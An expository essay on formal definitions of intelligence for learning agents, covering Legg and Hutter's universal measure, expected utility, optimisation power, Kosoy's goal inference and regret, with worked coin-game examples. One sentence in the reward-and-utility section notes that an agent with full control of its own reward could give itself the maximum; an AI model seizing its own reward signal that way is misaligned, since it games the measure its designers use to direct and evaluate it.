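# Defining the intelligence of learning agents: expected utility achieved and universal measures

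## Agents, environments and learned models

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a thermostat, a robot or a person. There are several exact definitions of an agent's intelligence, including one that scores an agent by how much it achieves and another that scores it by how fast it learns. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed scoring an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate. They began with an informal definition, condensing ten descriptions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

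Researchers still use Legg and Hutter's proposal. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place human-level and superhuman AI on its scale, but only to make the discussion concrete, and they compute no scores. To understand what these definitions measure, readers need a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal.

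### The cycle of action, observation and reward

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Mathematically, an environment is a collection of probabilities for each possible next observation and reward, given every possible past and action.

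Legg and Hutter used a numerical reward to set tasks because an agent may not understand language. A dog trainer similarly teaches a trick by giving treats at the right moments, since the dog wouldn't understand an explanation. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal, to collect reward. The environment determines what earns reward, so an evaluator can set a new task just by specifying a new environment.

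Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, worth one dollar in total, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If each coin independently lands heads with probability p, the chances of winning are as follows:

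| Guess | Chance of winning | p = 0.5 | p = 2/3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 2 | p² | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

With fair coins, the best guess is 1. Guessing 2 is better when p² > 2p(1 − p). Dividing both sides by p gives p > 2 − 2p, or p > 2/3. The coins' actual value of p is part of the true environment, the one the agent is in. The player may believe something else about the coins.

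A history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after every history. Both "always guess 1" and "guess 1 until more than two thirds of the coins have landed heads, then guess 2" are policies, but only the second uses the history. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and responses. If the coins are fair and the player always guesses 1, the history "one head, then two heads" has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out this calculation in general form.

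### Value and the weight of the future

The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward. It is calculated by multiplying each possible history's total reward by that history's probability and adding the results. Over two rounds with fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins nothing with probability 1/4, one dollar with probability 1/2 and two dollars with probability 1/4. The value of this policy is therefore one dollar.

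If the interaction never ends, total reward can grow without limit, and two policies that both earn an infinite amount cannot be ranked by total reward. Even when the totals are finite, the ranking can depend on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter imagine a steady agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and an exploring agent that averages 0.2 for the first 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000.

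The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power i, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with a company's profits, where a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now because today's dollar could earn interest. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and 0.004 if it is a hundred. Discounting makes the sum finite, but which agent scores higher depends on γ. The explorer's discounted average reward is only 0.21 at γ = 0.95, far below the steady agent's 0.9, but it rises to 0.94 at γ = 0.999.

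Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to depend on an adjustable parameter like the discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.95 looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. They considered weights that shrink as 1/i², under which an agent looks further ahead the older it gets, but chose the simpler option of admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. A Two Coins Game that met this condition might pay half a dollar for a correct guess in round one, a quarter in round two, and so on. With fair coins, always guessing 1 then has an expected payoff of 25 cents over one round, 37.5 cents over two, and 50 cents if the game never ends.

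This removes the parameter, but whoever specifies the environment now chooses how to trade off early and late reward. Genewein and colleagues state that no single trade-off is correct for tasks of unlimited length, so one has to pick a scheme. Leike keeps an explicit discount and requires only that its weights have a finite sum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, this condition guarantees that every environment has a best policy.

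### Reward and utility

An agent receives reward at each step, whereas utility is a number assigned to a whole outcome or history according to how good it is for a stated goal. Suppose a player earns $1 per win and has three rounds to win $2 for a bus fare. The player's utility is 1 for two or three wins and 0 otherwise, although total reward rises with every win. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has an expected reward of $1.50 and an expected utility of 0.5, the chance of getting home by bus.

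Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the discounted sum of rewards inside the expectation with a general utility function of the history, and the rest of the mathematics carries over. Hibbard justifies taking an expectation with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns an agent choosing between lotteries over outcomes. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats mixtures of lotteries, then some utility function exists whose expectation ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does.

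Researchers disagree about whether reward alone could express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the question precise by treating a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. It also distinguishes between goals whose reward the agent could work out from its own observations and goals whose reward it could not. For example, winning dollars is a goal of the first kind, while an absent friend's happiness may be one of the second.

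Reward and utility also differ in where definitions place them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe does not hand out rewards, and that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state. Humans do this interpretation internally, so a burn hurts because of how the body is built. But an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which would make the measure meaningless. Legg and Hutter consider it more accurate to put a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. Hibbard, whose concern is ethical design, includes the utility function in the definition of the agent. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places it outside both agent and environment, as a statement of the designer's problem. This last arrangement has an advantage for measuring intelligence, because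 an evaluator can score an agent that contains no representation of the goal.

### Learning a model and planning in it

If the player knew p, they could choose a guess by arithmetic. Leike uses "planning" for problems of this kind, in which the true environment is given and the only difficulty is computing a good policy. A learning agent must instead learn about the environment while acting in it.

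The standard account of how an agent should learn about its environment is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it has seen any data. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's probability by the probability that environment gave to the observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

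For example, suppose a player considers only two possibilities: the coins are fair (prior probability 0.75), or they land heads with p = 0.8 (prior probability 0.25). The first toss shows two heads.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of two heads | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.54 |
| Biased, p = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.1600 | 0.46 |

The candidates and their updated probabilities make up the player's learned model, which is an estimate from data of how the environment responds. The player predicts the next toss by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. Before the first toss, guessing 1 had a predicted chance of 0.455 of being right, and guessing 2 had 0.348. After it, the chances are 0.417 and 0.430, so the best guess changes from 1 to 2. If the next toss shows one head, the probability that the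 coins are fair rises to 0.65 and the best guess returns to 1.

Keeping both candidates changes the player's guess. After the first toss, the average value of p is about 0.64. This is below 2/3, so a player who replaced the two candidates with a single coin of that bias would keep guessing 1. But the chance of two heads depends on the square of p, and the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average. An agent that uses only a summary of its learned model can therefore choose a different action from one that uses the full model.

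The agent plans by using its model to look ahead through possible histories. For each action, it considers every response the model allows, weights each by its probability, and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step until its horizon. Hibbard compares this procedure to chess, with the environment as the opponent. Three guesses and three possible results give nine branches per round, so the number of histories grows to about 3.5 billion after ten rounds.

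In the plain Two Coins Game, the player's guess does not affect the coins, and the player sees how they land whatever the guess, so looking one round ahead is enough. Planning further ahead helps when the player has to pay for information. Suppose the player has one bet to make and may first pay to watch a practice toss. Without the toss, the best guess wins 45.5 cents on average. With it, the player would switch to 2 after seeing two heads and otherwise stay with 1, which wins 45.9 cents on average, so the toss is worth less than half a cent. Genewein and colleagues point out that a Bayesian planner explores in the same way. It seeks information when it expects the information to raise later reward, and it needs no separate bonus for novelty. Their chief example is AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments.

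*Model-free* agents learn a policy, or the value of each action, directly instead of planning in a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a general agent of this type, which performs Bayesian inference over predictors of its future reward and does not need to predict observations. Since value depends only on the actions an agent takes, the same measure applies to model-based and model-free agents.

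### Definitions and tests

A definition of intelligence states what the word means, while a test is a procedure that yields evidence about how much intelligence an agent has. The psychologist Edwin Boring merged the two in 1923 by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter distinguish the two and describe their own measure as a definition, not a practical test.

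In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, the policy of always guessing 1 has an exact value of 50 cents a round, but a test of 20 rounds gives only an estimate of it. Although the policy wins ten rounds on average, it wins seven or fewer in about 13 per cent of such tests. More rounds would make the estimate more precise, but they would not show how well the player would do with biased coins or in a different game.

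A definition is operational if it names something that one could observe or compute. Boring's definition qualifies because one can observe test scores. The value of a stated policy in a fully specified environment also qualifies, since one can calculate it or estimate it by playing enough rounds. Legg and Hutter's measure is precise but not operational in this strict sense, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment, which no algorithm can compute in general.

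Legg and Hutter defend this by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s random when it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, when no method can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a finite set of statistical tests. For any such set, some sequence with an obvious pattern can pass. If the only test counts 0s and 1s, then 010101… passes. Adding a test that the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur equally often rules out that sequence, but 00110011… passes both tests. Anyone who defined randomness by these tests would have to call 00110011… random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept in its strongest form and then look for better tests of it.

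The comparison with randomness is a good answer to the complaint that a definition must be easy to measure, but it is less useful for choosing between definitions. A rival definition that weighted environments differently, or required success in fewer of them, could be just as exact and just as impossible to test in finite time, and the comparison would support it equally well.

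## Intelligence as expected utility achieved

One exact definition scores an agent by how well it does on average at a stated goal in a stated environment. To apply it, an evaluator names the agent's policy π, an environment μ, and a utility function U that gives a number to every history. The agent's intelligence, relative to μ and U, is the value of its policy:

V(π, μ, U) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × U(h)

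The sum runs over all possible histories h, and P(h | π, μ) is the probability of h when π acts in μ. An evaluator interested in several environments gives each one a weight w(μ), with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the values:

V(π, w, U) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ, U)

Both quantities are expected utility achieved. The probabilities come from the environments the evaluator has named. (Whether the agent's own beliefs should supply them instead is a separate dispute.)

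A learner plays ten rounds of the Two Coins Game and gets one unit of utility for each win. The coins are either fair or two-headed. The learner guesses 1 in the first round, then guesses 2 for as long as every toss has shown two heads. If any toss shows something else, it guesses 1 from then on.

| Policy | Fair coins | Two-headed coins | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
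| Always guess 2 | 2.50 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Learner | 4.92 | 9 | 6.96 |

The learner has the highest average score, although it comes second in each environment. An evaluator who put 90% of the weight on the two-headed coins would instead rank "always guess 2" first, by 9.25 to 8.59, so a score means little unless the evaluator states the weights.

The definition is operational because the evaluator can score an agent from its play, without knowing how it chooses its guesses. Some comparisons take far more play than others. With two-headed coins, one game is enough to distinguish the learner from "always guess 1". With fair coins, the two differ by 0.08 wins a game, while luck typically moves the total by about 1.6, so the evaluator would need roughly 2,900 games with each agent to see a gap of two standard errors.

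The choice of utility function matters just as much. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring counted as success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### From informal definitions to a score

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Success at a goal recurs throughout the collection. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants from life, which might be good grades for one person and basketball for another. The engineer James Albus came close to defining intelligence as expected utility achieved. He described an intelligent system as one that acts appropriately under uncertainty, where appropriate action is whatever raises the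 probability of success. That probability equals expected utility if utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Legg and Hutter identified three features common to the definitions of intelligence they collected. Intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it concerns success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. The value of a policy in one environment captures the first two features, and averaging over environments captures part of the third.

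Some of the definitions concern learning itself. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Roger Schank wrote that it means getting better over time. Legg and Hutter reply that learning is implicit in their definition, because an agent needs it to succeed in a wide range of environments. The table above supports them for the average score. Within a single environment, however, a policy that happens to start with the right answer scores higher than one that has to find it, so the score there does not measure learning.

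Luke Muehlhauser defended the emphasis on achievement in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that people mostly care whether an AI performs well enough to replace human workers or improve itself, and much less whether it does so by brute-force calculation or with consciousness. Judging by performance also allows comparisons between very different agents. He quoted Albus's demand that a definition cover the range from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer.

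Muehlhauser offered this as a working definition and compared it with the term "self-driving car". Nobody had settled whether a car that followed a buried cable would qualify, but engineers made progress with exact measures such as accident rates and the share of a journey that a car could manage unaided. In 1995, one car crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. That figure measures performance on one goal and one route, so it doesn't show how the car would have coped with snow.

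### Money, bodies and other resources

A billion dollars would increase almost anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them cleverer. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises this objection to the informal definition, and adds that physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and powerful friends also help people succeed, though few would call them intelligence.

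A commenter on that essay replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. It is therefore part of the environment, and an evaluator should hold it fixed when comparing two agents. Suppose a rich player has access to a table that pays $100 for each correct guess of a fair coin flip, while a poor player sits at a table that pays $1. The rich player always guesses 0 and the poor player always guesses 1.

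| Policy | $1 table | $100 table |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 (rich player) | $0.25 a round | $25 a round |
| Always guess 1 (poor player) | $0.50 a round | $50 a round |

At their current tables, the rich player earns fifty times as much as the poor player. But the poor player's policy would earn twice as much as the rich player's at either table. Swapping the policies between the tables separates the effect of the player from the effect of the money.

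The essay finds this definition not fully satisfactory. Strength and charisma seem to be properties of a person just as much as intelligence is, since all of them depend on the body. The phrase "a wide range of environments" also does not exclude money, which would have helped people in any job and any country between 1900 and 2020. People usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence, yet knowing when US presidents were born and died is useful in fewer situations than having a billion dollars.

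The commenter answered that the formal measure evaluates algorithms. An algorithm can contain or learn social skills, so some of what people call charisma counts, but physical strength does not, because it depends on the body that the algorithm controls. This rule is workable for software, which an evaluator can move from one robot to another. A human mind can be moved to another body only in a thought experiment, and the boundary between agent and environment is less clear once the agent is itself a physical part of the world. In a definition that Legg and Hutter collected, the computer scientist John McCarthy had already made this restriction by calling intelligence the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals.

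An evaluator who holds resources fixed must also specify their level. A policy that would run a large company well might do worse than another at living on ten dollars a day, in which case their ranking would depend on how much money the evaluator gave them.

*“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests a different way to separate intelligence from wealth and charisma, which mostly help an agent carry out its plans. Intelligence also helps the agent choose or develop plans that fit its values. The paper's reason for the distinction is that some well-meaning agents have counterproductive plans. More intelligence may lead them to change those plans, while more money may only help them carry the plans out faster. This is a good reason to distinguish intelligence from other assets, but it does not provide a way to score intelligence.

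Computing power and time are resources too. Muehlhauser considers an agent more intelligent than another if it achieves as much with far fewer resources, and suggests dividing achievement by resources used. But if achievement is measured as expected utility, subtracting a constant from every utility can change which agent ranks higher, even though it changes nobody's preferences. Suppose agent A achieves a utility of 0.9 with 100 units of computing and agent B achieves 0.3 with 10 units. B has the higher ratio, 0.03 against 0.009. If 0.29 is subtracted from every utility, the ratios become 0.001 for B and 0.0061 for A, so A ranks higher.

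Giving both agents the same amount of computing avoids the problem. Subtracting a penalty for each unit of computing also avoids it, but someone then has to choose the size of the penalty. In a footnote, Muehlhauser sketches a more exact definition that averages over standard distributions of preferences and environments and penalizes resource use.

### Specialists

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. When the environment is chess and the goal is to win, Deep Blue's expected utility was higher than almost any human's. By the definition, it was therefore highly intelligent relative to chess, but this doesn't show how well it would do at anything else.

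Many people would hesitate to call such a machine intelligent without qualification. Legg and Hutter give a reason in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005): most definitions stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the agent does not fully know its environment in advance and so must be able to deal with many possibilities, "not just a few specific situations". An average over environments can express this. Suppose an evaluator tests agents on 100 equally weighted games. A chess machine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else averages 0.01, while an all-rounder that scores 0.3 at every game averages 0.3. If chess had half the weight, the machine would lead by 0.5 to 0.3. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence extends the sum to every computable environment.

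Another source of unease about Deep Blue is its heavy reliance on brute-force search. The definition doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions, so a machine that looked up every move in an enormous table would get the same score. Including a wide range of environments makes such tables less practical, since they would need an entry for every situation in every game, but it doesn't rule them out. Anyone who thinks a perfect lookup table has no intelligence needs a definition that refers to how the agent works.

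### Comparing agents with different goals

Agents with different goals are harder to compare, because a utility function has no natural scale or zero point. If U represents an agent's preferences between lotteries, then aU + b represents them equally well for any positive a and any b. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that only ratios of utility differences are meaningful. If one agent scores 90 on its own utility function and another scores 0.6 on a different one, these scores do not show which did better.

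One way to make them comparable is to measure each agent against a random policy and the best policy in the same environment:

normalised score = (V − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

Adding b to every utility doesn't change the score, because b cancels in each difference. Multiplying every utility by a doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by a. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

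A player trying to win ten rounds of the Two Coins Game with fair coins guesses 1 in seven rounds and 2 in the other three, for an expected 4.25 wins. Random guessing wins 3.33 on average and the best policy wins 5, so the player's normalised score is 0.92 / 1.67 = 0.55. The same score can be calculated for a heating controller whose utility is minus the average distance from a target temperature, in degrees Celsius. If random switching achieves −6, the best policy −1 and the controller −2, the controller's score is 4 / 5 = 0.8. In Fahrenheit the three values are −10.8, −1.8 and −3.6, and the score is still 0.8.

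The controller obtains 80 per cent of the possible improvement over chance and the player obtains 55 per cent. The controller may still have had the easier problem, since almost any sensible rule might reach 0.8 at heating a room. The calculation also requires the value of the best policy, which is easy to find for coins but not for chess.

The choice of reference points also matters. Replacing the random policy with the worst possible outcome, though seemingly simpler, lets an invented outcome with no chance of happening distort the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found the same problem in a measure that starts from the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is winning nothing, the player scores 4.25 / 5 = 0.85 and a random guesser scores 0.67. Adding a disaster with a utility of −1,000, which no policy ever brings about, raises both scores above 0.99.

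A random baseline isn't affected by imagining worse outcomes, but it does depend on the list of actions. If the rules also let players guess "7 heads", which never wins, random guessing falls to 2.5 wins and the same player's score rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Intelligence could also be measured by comparing each agent with a population, as IQ tests do. Legg and Hutter reject this for machines because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the population changes as technology advances. An agent's score would then fall whenever someone built a better one, even if its own behaviour stayed the same.

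### Optimisation power

The definition does not require the agent to receive a reward, and leaving the reward out removes a source of confusion. When an experimenter trains an animal with food, the result depends both on how well the animal solves the task and on how soon it learns what the task is. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this difficulty in their own approach. Without a reward, though, the evaluator needs another way to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

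If the evaluator knows only which outcomes the agent prefers, and not by how much, there is still something to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a method in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The evaluator ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the agent's optimisation power in bits:

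optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes, including that one, are at least as good, and 4/1,024 is 1/256, or 2 to the power −8, so the optimisation power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, so the best outcome scores 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit and the worst none.

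Because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, it avoids the problem of scale and zero point, but it also discards information about how much better one outcome is than another. An agent that reaches the second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* gives a more extreme case, in which all solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half have values of at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

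An agent can also score bits by luck. One that picks at random from the 1,024 outcomes averages about 1.44 bits, because it occasionally lands near the top. The measure ignores effort too, as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected. An agent that can try outcomes at random and keep the best one needs 256 attempts, on average, to find one that scores at least 8 bits. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that bits in a single domain were not meant to be intelligence, which he defines in the essay as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

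When outcomes are not equally likely, the evaluator weights them by how probable each would be without the agent. The score then measures how improbable a result at least that good would be without an optimiser. Yudkowsky takes highly optimised outcomes as strong evidence that an optimiser produced them. A commenter objected that this depends on what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser in the situation would have reached at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

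Finding the probabilities without the agent is difficult. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same outcome should be assigned different numbers of bits in the two places. To set the default probabilities correctly, the evaluator must already know what makes one task harder than another, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists the objective measurement of optimisation as an open problem.

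### Comparing a policy with random policies

Yudkowsky also suggested applying the idea to plans, by asking how rare it is for a plan to have such high expected utility. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has developed a measure of this kind. According to the summary in *PreDCA*, it has the form

g(G | U) = −log Pr [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

Here G is the agent's program, G\* is the policy it carries out, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the program and the rest of the world, like a slot that the program occupies. The evaluator replaces the program with a random policy π and finds the probability that π achieves at least as much expected utility as G\*. With logarithms to base 2, a policy scores 8 bits if only one random policy in 256 does at least as well. Everything outside the slot stays the same, including the agent's money and body, so the measure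 already accounts for the billion-dollar objection.

In this example, the Two Coins Game lasts two rounds. A policy consists of a first guess, plus a second guess for each of the three possible results of the first toss, so there are 3⁴ = 81 policies. Suppose the evaluator draws each policy with equal probability. The learner in the table guesses 1 first, then 2 if the first toss gave two heads and 1 otherwise.

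| Policy | Wins, fair coins | Bits, fair coins | Wins, two-headed coins | Bits, two-headed coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1.00 | 6.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guess 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 3.17 |
| Learner | 0.94 | 4.02 | 1 | 0.85 |

With fair coins, the learner wins only 6 per cent less than the best policy, "always guess 1", but scores 2.3 bits less. The score in bits measures how rare a level of performance is, whereas the value measures how good it is. Five of the 81 policies do at least as well as the learner, but no other policy does as well as "always guess 1".

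The measure ranks policies by expected utility and uses only the ranking. Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities therefore has no effect, nor does adding an imaginary disaster that no policy could cause. These are two of the properties that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* aims for. However, the evaluator must choose the probabilities for drawing policies. Suppose half the probability is split equally among the three policies that always repeat the same guess, and the other half equally among all 81. With fair coins, the score of "Always guess 1" then drops from 6.34 bits to 2.53, although it plays exactly as before.

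### Inferring the goal from behaviour

All these scores require a goal. If nobody knows the agent's goal, an evaluator could average over many. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones. A reader's comment on it mentions a similar measure by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which uses probabilities over both goals and environments. Averaging over goals suits an agent that will pursue whatever goal someone gives it. A chess program that can only try to win would do badly at losing quickly or keeping its queen, and the average would therefore rate it as less intelligent.

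The alternative is to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. The standard objection is that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. For any policy, however foolish, one can define a utility function that is 1 if the agent's actions follow that policy and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal. By this reasoning, a table is an expert at being exactly the table it is. *PreDCA* uses this example to explain why Kosoy's proposal penalises complicated goals.

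The penalty depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. If K(U) is the complexity of a utility function U, the probability that agent G has the goal U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

The base-2 logarithm of this expression is g(G | U) − K(U). A goal is more plausible when the agent is unusually good at achieving it, and each extra bit needed to describe the goal lowers this logarithm by one.

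*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. Her goal might be to take exactly those four things in that order, or it might be to pick red things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she chooses each time from 16 kinds of fruit and vegetable, four of which are red. Four random picks would all be red with probability 1/256, so the red goal scores 8 bits. They would match the exact list with probability 1/65,536, so that goal scores 16 bits. The number of bits needed to describe each goal is then subtracted. If "pick red things" takes 5 bits and the list takes 21, the net scores are 3 and −5. The simple goal scores 8 bits higher, which makes it 256 times as probable.

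A penalty on goals alone still gives some strange results. A coin that lands heads 30 times in a row scores 30 bits, relative to random sequences, for the very short goal "land heads", so it would look like a determined agent. Yudkowsky answers in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a description of events in terms of goals must be shorter than any alternative, and "the coin always comes up heads" is already as short as "the coin wants to come up heads".

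Kosoy's measure can reflect this if the random policies also favour simplicity, so that the probability of drawing a policy is roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity. The chance of drawing something at least as good as the coin's policy can't be lower than the chance of drawing that policy. So g cannot exceed the policy's own complexity by more than a small constant, and g − K(U) can be large only when the behaviour takes many more bits to describe than the goal. The coin's behaviour is no more complicated than its supposed goal, so its score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero for any utility function that merely restates what the agent does, which answers the standard objection.

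This version gives too little credit for perfect play. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, if it had enough time. Perfect chess therefore has low complexity, and a perfect player would earn few bits. The measure would reflect the player's skill only if the random draw also disfavoured policies that take very long to compute.

By contrast, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse can move towards or away from a piece of cheese. They first describe how the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese affect one another. They then suppose that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, work out how it would behave if so, and compare that with what it does. If the mouse moves towards the cheese in 90 of 100 trials,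 a model that gives this move a 90% probability predicts the mouse's moves about 0.53 bits better, on average, than a fair coin would. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the gain would be one bit.

The method works with a known utility function or with a set of candidates. The evaluator has to keep that set small, because some utility function will always predict a consistent agent perfectly. A goal can also predict an agent's behaviour well without the agent achieving it, since, as *Focus* argues, an agent can pursue a goal and still be bad at it. *Focus* measures how far a system is trying to reach a goal by comparing its policy with those that reinforcement learning produces for that goal, deliberately including policies that are far from optimal.

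Kosoy wants to infer goals for use in PreDCA, a proposed design for an AI that would identify its user, infer the user's utility function from past actions and then help to achieve it. The design has since been renamed Physicalist Superimitation, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that widely used methods for training AI systems on human judgements similarly assume that a reward or utility function can represent human preferences well.

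Even with a penalty on complexity, an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine its goal, because the behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a player facing fair coins always guesses 2. The player may want to win and wrongly believe that the coins nearly always land heads, or may know that the coins are fair and want to lose, in which case no guess is better than 2. Both goals are simple, and both explanations predict the same guesses. The player's score is the lowest possible if the first explanation is right and the highest possible if the second is right.

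## Speed of learning and regret

An agent can achieve high expected utility because it learns quickly or because it already knows what to do. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes the adult would know to avoid, so the adult scores higher on most tasks. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has acquired.

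Legg and Hutter see this as a disagreement about time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. In their view, intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Most IQ tests measure this only indirectly because they consist of one-off problems, and a quick learner with little schooling may do badly on them. In a "dynamic test", the tester gives feedback after each answer and watches how the person adapts. Such tests cost more and leave more room for the tester's bias, but a program can do the testing when the subject is a machine.

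### Cumulative regret

Cumulative regret is the expected reward that an agent gives up by not following the best policy for its environment. If V_m(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π over the first m steps in environment μ, then

R_m(π, μ) = max V_m(π′, μ) − V_m(π, μ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Legg and Hutter's steady agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, and their exploring agent averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0. If no policy can earn more than 1.0 a cycle, their totals and regrets are as follows:

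| Cycles | Steady total | Explorer total | Steady regret | Explorer regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 | 10 | 64 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 | 100 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,936 | 1,000 | 64 |

The steady agent's regret grows by 0.1 per cycle indefinitely, while the explorer's stops growing at 64. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some agent can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning its average regret per step approaches zero.

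Within a single environment, regret ranks agents the same way total reward does, and an adult who already knows the answer has no regret. Regret measures learning when an agent has to keep it low in every environment of a class. In the ten-round Two Coins Game, "always guess 1" has a regret of 0 with fair coins and 10 with two-headed coins, while "always guess 2" has regrets of 2.5 and 0. The learner, which guesses 1 first and then 2 for as long as every toss has shown two heads, has regrets of 0.08 and 1. Its largest regret is the smallest of the three, so it would rank first under the minimax-regret criterion, which compares agents by their largest regret.

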